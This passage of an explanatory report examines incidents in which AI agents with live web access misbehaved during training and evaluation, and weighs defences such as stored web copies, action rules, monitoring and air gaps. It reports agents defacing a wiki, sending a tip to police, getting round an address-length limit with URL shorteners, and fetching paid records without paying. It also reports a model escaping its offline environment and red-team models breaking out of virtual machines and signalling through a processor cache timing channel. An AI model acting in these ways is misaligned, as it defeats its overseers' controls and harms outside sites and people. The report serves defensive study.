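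Better instructions might have prevented the police tip, but the model in the other Haiku case already had the right instruction. A URL filter would not have helped in either case. A police department's page about an unsolved crime is a legitimate government page, and its address doesn't show whether a model is reading the appeal for information or answering it.

Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal, and the cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. To its knowledge, none involved customer data or its internal systems. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to their crime centre, but they objected strongly to Anthropic's delay in discovering it. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

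The company restricted live web access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. ANI reports that the new tools blocked all the reported cases in a test. Tools designed after an incident would be expected to block it, so the result doesn't show how many new kinds of misuse they would catch.

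### How much comfort to take from "mostly routine"

OpenAI says that most of the activity it has reviewed was routine, which is probably true because a research agent spends most of its time opening pages. But if agents made 100 million requests and 99.999% of them only read public pages, the remaining 1,000 could still include every incident described here. An outsider would need to know the total number of requests to judge how much activity was not routine.

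The known cases are also a minimum, because OpenAI has not finished its review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to analyse vast volumes of activity logs. Outsiders brought the German wiki to public attention, and Transluce found activity and reported it to OpenAI.

Much of the documented damage is small. The agents defaced a little-used wiki, sent the police one piece of spam and read a lot of public data. The leaked images and the Australian breach are more serious, as is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents also carried out during an evaluation. The minor cases still matter as evidence about the controls, because a model that can post harmless nonsense on a site could post something worse.

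### Reading a site and acting on it

Category filters classify sites by subject, but the harm in these cases came from what the model did on them. A filter for adult and phishing sites would allow the programming wiki, the financial regulator, the university and the police department, and several of these would be obvious choices for an allowlist. Unwanted actions often matter most on trusted sites, because people act on a tip to the police but may ignore a comment on an abandoned blog.

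Blocking every site that accepts input is unrealistic because it would remove search engines, encyclopaedias and most government services, along with much of what makes live access useful.

A developer therefore needs rules about actions as well as addresses. WebGPT's list of commands served as such a rule. A similar rule for current agents would let them open pages on most sites but block form submissions, uploads and logins, except on sites the developer controls. An agent practising filling in a government form, for example, could submit only the practice copy. The proxy would have to keep blocking submissions to the real site even when the practice copy fails to load, because that is when the agent is most likely to try the real site.

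Reading can cause harm too. An agent that opens thousands of pages a minute may slow a small site for other users, and one that reads fee-only records takes them without permission. A search query can also reveal private text to the search company. So the rules should limit how fast an agent reads and what it may include in a query, and require it to follow each site's terms.

The rules can also fail in practice. OpenAI meant the agents on the German wiki only to read, but they wrote to it thousands of times. A developer can test for this with the kind of tripwire that Nakano and colleagues proposed. It could set up its own editable page at an address the filter allows, tell the agents not to change anything, and stop the run as soon as one does.

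## Training on a stored copy of the web

Rules about what an agent may do on a website have to work on every site the agent can reach. A developer can avoid much of this problem by limiting the model to searching and opening pages the developer has already saved. If the model then submits a comment under the nurse's post, the comment won't reach the blogging platform.

Researchers who study search engines have long used fixed document collections, mainly to make their results comparable. OpenAI now uses a much larger stored copy of the web to train its most advanced models, and its main reason is security.

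### How a stored copy works

The developer first chooses which pages to store. A broad copy could start from a Common Crawl archive, and a narrow one from sites relevant to a particular set of training tasks. If the tasks include questions about burns, the copy should have several good pages on burns, as well as some poor and irrelevant ones, so that the model gets practice in telling them apart.

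The developer then filters the pages by address and content, as it would for any training collection, and removes pages that give away the answers to the tasks.

Next, software builds a search index. A keyword index records which pages contain each word. A search then ranks those pages by how often they use the words in the query, giving more weight to words that are rare on other pages. An embedding index represents each page's meaning as a list of numbers, so a search for "scald" can find a page that mentions burns but never uses the word "scald".

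During training, the model sends its query to a search server on the developer's network, and the server returns addresses and short extracts. The model requests the nurse's post by its usual address. The server normalises the address, looks it up and sends back the stored text. Links in the post work if the pages they lead to are also in the copy.

If a page isn't in the copy, the server returns an error. This is easy to get wrong because an ordinary web cache fetches missing pages from the real site. A developer who adapts such software has to turn off this fetching, and should also block outside connections elsewhere in the network in case somebody turns it back on.

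A stored copy works like an allowlist of saved pages. A site on an ordinary allowlist may change after it is approved, but a saved page stays as it was when the filters checked it. This stops the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues studied, as long as the attacker buys the domain after the developer saved the page.

Forms and applications take more work. A saved web form can't process what the model types into it, so the developer has to build a working imitation. When an imitation of a government form failed to load, one of Anthropic's models went to the real form instead. A model limited to the stored copy would get an error and couldn't reach the real form.

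OpenAI also sells a form of offline search. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organisations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT searches OpenAI's own index and saved pages. This is a customer product, not the training environment, but the two probably share many limitations.

### Stored pages and live pages compared

| | Live web | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|
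| Freshness | Current version of each page | Version from the day the developer saved it |
| Coverage | Any page the proxy allows | Saved pages only |
| Repeatability | Results can change between attempts | Same results until the developer changes the copy |
| Cost | Mostly per search and per page | Mostly crawling, storage and indexing at the start |
| Effect on outside sites | Traffic, and possibly edits, uploads or attacks | Traffic from the original crawl only, if the isolation holds |
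| Checking content | While the model waits | Before training, with time for slow filters and human review |

OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any given page in its offline search on a fixed schedule, and the results may not show when a page was saved. In training, old pages do little harm if the answer key is equally old. But if a saved page gives last year's population of Ohio and the answer key has this year's, a model that reads the page correctly gets no reward. The developer should store the date each page was saved so that the model can learn to detect outdated sources.

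Coverage is a harder problem. OpenAI says a page may be missing or incomplete because the site blocks crawlers, the page requires a login, scripts assemble it in the visitor's browser, or it is new or seldom visited. Some sites also create pages on request. A statistics site with five menus of 20 options each can produce 3.2 million different tables, and hardly anyone would save them all. An agent that trains only on stored pages will get little practice with such a site unless the developer builds an imitation of it.

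Stored pages make reinforcement learning easier to interpret because every attempt at a task starts from the same material. The training procedure compares several attempts at one task, and on the live web an attempt may fail only because a site was down. With stored pages, staff can also reconstruct exactly which pages the model opened and what was on them if something goes wrong.

Which option costs less depends on how often the model searches. A team that tests an agent on 50 questions has little reason to build its own copy of the web. A developer whose models make millions of searches may save money with a stored copy, which also reduces the load on other people's servers. If a thousand attempts all open the nurse's post, her platform gets a thousand requests if they use the live web, but only one if they use a stored copy.

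The main advantage of a stored copy for filtering is time. A proxy that spent a minute checking each live page would make browsing almost unusable. A developer with a stored copy can have a large model spend a minute on a doubtful page, ask a person to read it, or leave it out until someone has time. This allows much better filters, though they may still miss some harmful pages.

### ZeroSearch and BrowseComp-Plus

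Two research projects from 2025 give some idea of how well agents can learn and be tested without the live web.

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents without a search engine during reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent searched, a second language model wrote documents that looked like search results.

The researchers first recorded an agent's searches with a real search engine. They separated the documents that had led to correct answers from those that had led to wrong ones, and fine-tuned the second model on both kinds. They could then make it write useful or useless documents by changing a few words in its prompt. While training the agent, they gradually increased the share of useless documents so that its searches became harder.

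They then tested the agents with real Google searches on seven sets of questions. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as agents trained with Google, and a 14-billion-parameter simulator gave slightly better results. They estimated that 64,000 Google searches through a paid service would cost about $587, compared with $71 for running the larger simulator to handle the same number.

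This is good evidence that a model can learn to search without using the web, at least for questions with short factual answers. It is weaker evidence about browsing, because the agents read search results and did not have to navigate websites. The simulator could also make things up, so an agent may learn how to search from the simulated documents but shouldn't learn facts from them.

A URL filter can't screen documents from a simulated search engine, because a model generates them and they have no URLs. But that model was trained on web text and could reproduce harmful parts of it, so the developer still needs a content filter for its output.

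Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* to test agents. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and adds about 100,000 documents for the agents to search. For each question, these include documents that people confirmed as supporting the answer and others that look relevant but don't help.

With a keyword index, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly, and Search-R1, a much smaller open model, answered 3.86%. With a good embedding index, GPT-5 answered 70.1% and made fewer searches. The documents stayed the same, so GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points can be attributed to the better index. On the live web, a search company can change its pages and ranking at any time, so an outsider can't easily make this comparison.

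The scores don't measure how well an agent would do on the live web, because the collection is tiny by comparison and the researchers made sure it contained the evidence for every answer. A developer can still use the scores to compare two agents, but not to estimate how often an agent fails for real users.

### OpenAI's policy of 23 October 2026

OpenAI announced a new approach to its training environment in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October 2026. The company has removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It replaced that access with what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages, where models can learn to browse, search and use applications. Agents still have web browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with approved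 agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most testing.

On 20 September, a model got out of this offline environment through a network misconfiguration, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. By OpenAI's account, the environment already existed when the model got out, although ETV Bharat dates the internet-free method to 1 October. The stored copy let the model read pages without a live connection but did not prevent it from making one. OpenAI spent the pause strengthening the barriers meant to prevent such connections.

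OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three of these barriers. A sandbox limits what the model's programs may do, virtual machines separate those programs from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors the models. It writes that the July attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

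OpenAI tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break them. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that this used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some of the models escaped from their virtual machines. Others, on machines that were meant to be isolated from each other, communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences and contributed fixes to open-source software, including the Linux kernel. Such tests are now part of the safety cases (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) that the company uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed.

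OpenAI intends to block internet access during training until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI would also have to believe that more access won't weaken safety, and that it hasn't said when or how the necessary improvements will come. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has met the condition, and it has published no threshold that outsiders could check. On 18 November, OpenAI repeated that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

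The policy still allows finished models to use the web. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment and other controls once employees and customers use it. This order makes sense, but some faults may appear only on real websites, and staff would then discover them later than if the model had trained on the live web. UNN notes that it is still unknown how well training on saved pages will work compared with training on the open internet.

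### The remaining connections, and the cost of cutting them

The computers that train OpenAI's models still have some external connections. Kitson reports that OpenAI says they cannot yet be completely isolated because some monitoring and testing requires these connections. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard.

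These connections were a weakness. OpenAI wrote that its agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. It also said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The second statement sounds more reassuring, but both can be true if the routes were limited, difficult to use or easy to detect. OpenAI has since patched the services, tightened the network rules and told the vendors.

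An address filter can't fully solve this problem. Even if it blocks every address except that of a logging server, a flaw in the logging software may let a model use that server to pass requests on to the web. Someone still has to check the software on the allowed servers, though a short allowlist reduces the number of programs to check.

The most drastic solution is an air gap, physically disconnecting the data centre from the internet. According to UNN, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would then practically have to work inside the data centres, wherever those are. He called this a huge overhead and wasn't convinced that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone.

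Adler's objection applies much less to a stored copy, since researchers can still work remotely. But a stored copy without an air gap depends on software barriers, and OpenAI found in its own tests that these can have serious flaws. Nobody has published the figures needed to properly compare the drawbacks and benefits. Adler's point about acting alone is also partly about competition, so it would be weaker if all the leading developers had to separate their data centres.

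Even the less drastic measures have been expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and examined the workloads one by one. A smaller developer with fewer kinds of training runs might find this easier, but would also have fewer people to do the work.

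OpenAI says that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. It can test the first claim fairly easily with attacks it stages itself, because it knows when they happen. But nobody can count the real attempts that the monitors missed, much as nobody can tell from a filter's log which harmful pages got through.

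### Anthropic's restriction on internal evaluations

Anthropic announced its own restriction two weeks before OpenAI did. It covers all internal evaluations, whereas Anthropic had previously cut off live access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal.

OpenAI's policy mainly covers training, while Anthropic's covers evaluation. Neither ANI nor Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has generally banned live web access in training, although the company is also reviewing records from its training environments. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

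The restriction also doesn't cover everything Anthropic does internally. In one of the two cases where Claude Mythos 5 obtained records without paying the fee, an Anthropic researcher was using the model for ordinary work, so a ban limited to evaluations would not have prevented it. For internal use, Anthropic relies on tools that detect and block such behaviour.

Some of Anthropic's models had also used free URL shorteners to get around a limit on the length of addresses they could open, which Anthropic had set to prevent certain attacks. This does not work on a stored copy of the web unless the copy includes a page saved under the shortened address.

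Anthropic points out that the public web-search tests developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default. Dropping such a test makes it harder to compare Claude with other models, and running it offline may produce scores that aren't comparable with live ones. A shared document set like BrowseComp-Plus avoids both problems if enough developers use it.

### Harmful pages in the stored copy

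Saved pages can still be harmful. OpenAI warns users of its offline search that saved content can be wrong, outdated or incomplete, and can contain malicious instructions. Any harmful page that the filters missed stays in the copy until somebody finds it.

The model may also open such a page many times. In ordinary training on a deduplicated collection, the model processes most pages only once or a few times. In reinforcement learning, a page that ranks well for a common query may come up in thousands of attempts. Suppose a copy of 20 million pages contains 2,000 harmful ones. Most of them may never appear in a search, but the model might open one of them 5,000 times. A random sample of the copy would probably miss that page, so the developer should also sample from the log of opened pages, where it appears 5,000 times.

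Hidden instructions can do less damage offline. If a page tells the agent to send a password to an outside address, the message shouldn't arrive. But the agent may still try to send it, and if this doesn't lower its reward, training will do little to discourage it. A developer could add known hidden instructions to the copy and penalise the agent for obeying them. This would teach resistance to similar instructions, though not necessarily to new ones.

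A developer that filters hazardous technical knowledge out of the main training text should apply the same filter to the stored copy. Otherwise the model can look the information up there. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in their filtered models.

Storing a copy of the web makes the problems with illegal images and personal data worse. A developer that saves an illegal image may hold it for months, so it has to run hash matching before storing images. A text-only copy avoids this problem but loses charts, maps and the visual layout that agents need to learn to use a browser. If someone takes an old CV off their website, a model with live access can no longer open it there, but the CV remains in the stored copy. The developer can use a separate machine to check regularly which pages have disappeared from the web, and then delete them from the copy.

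Once someone finds a harmful page, the developer can delete it from the stored copy so that no later run opens it, and can check the logs to see which earlier runs did. Deleting the page doesn't undo what a model learned from it, so the developer may have to return to a version of the model saved before those runs.
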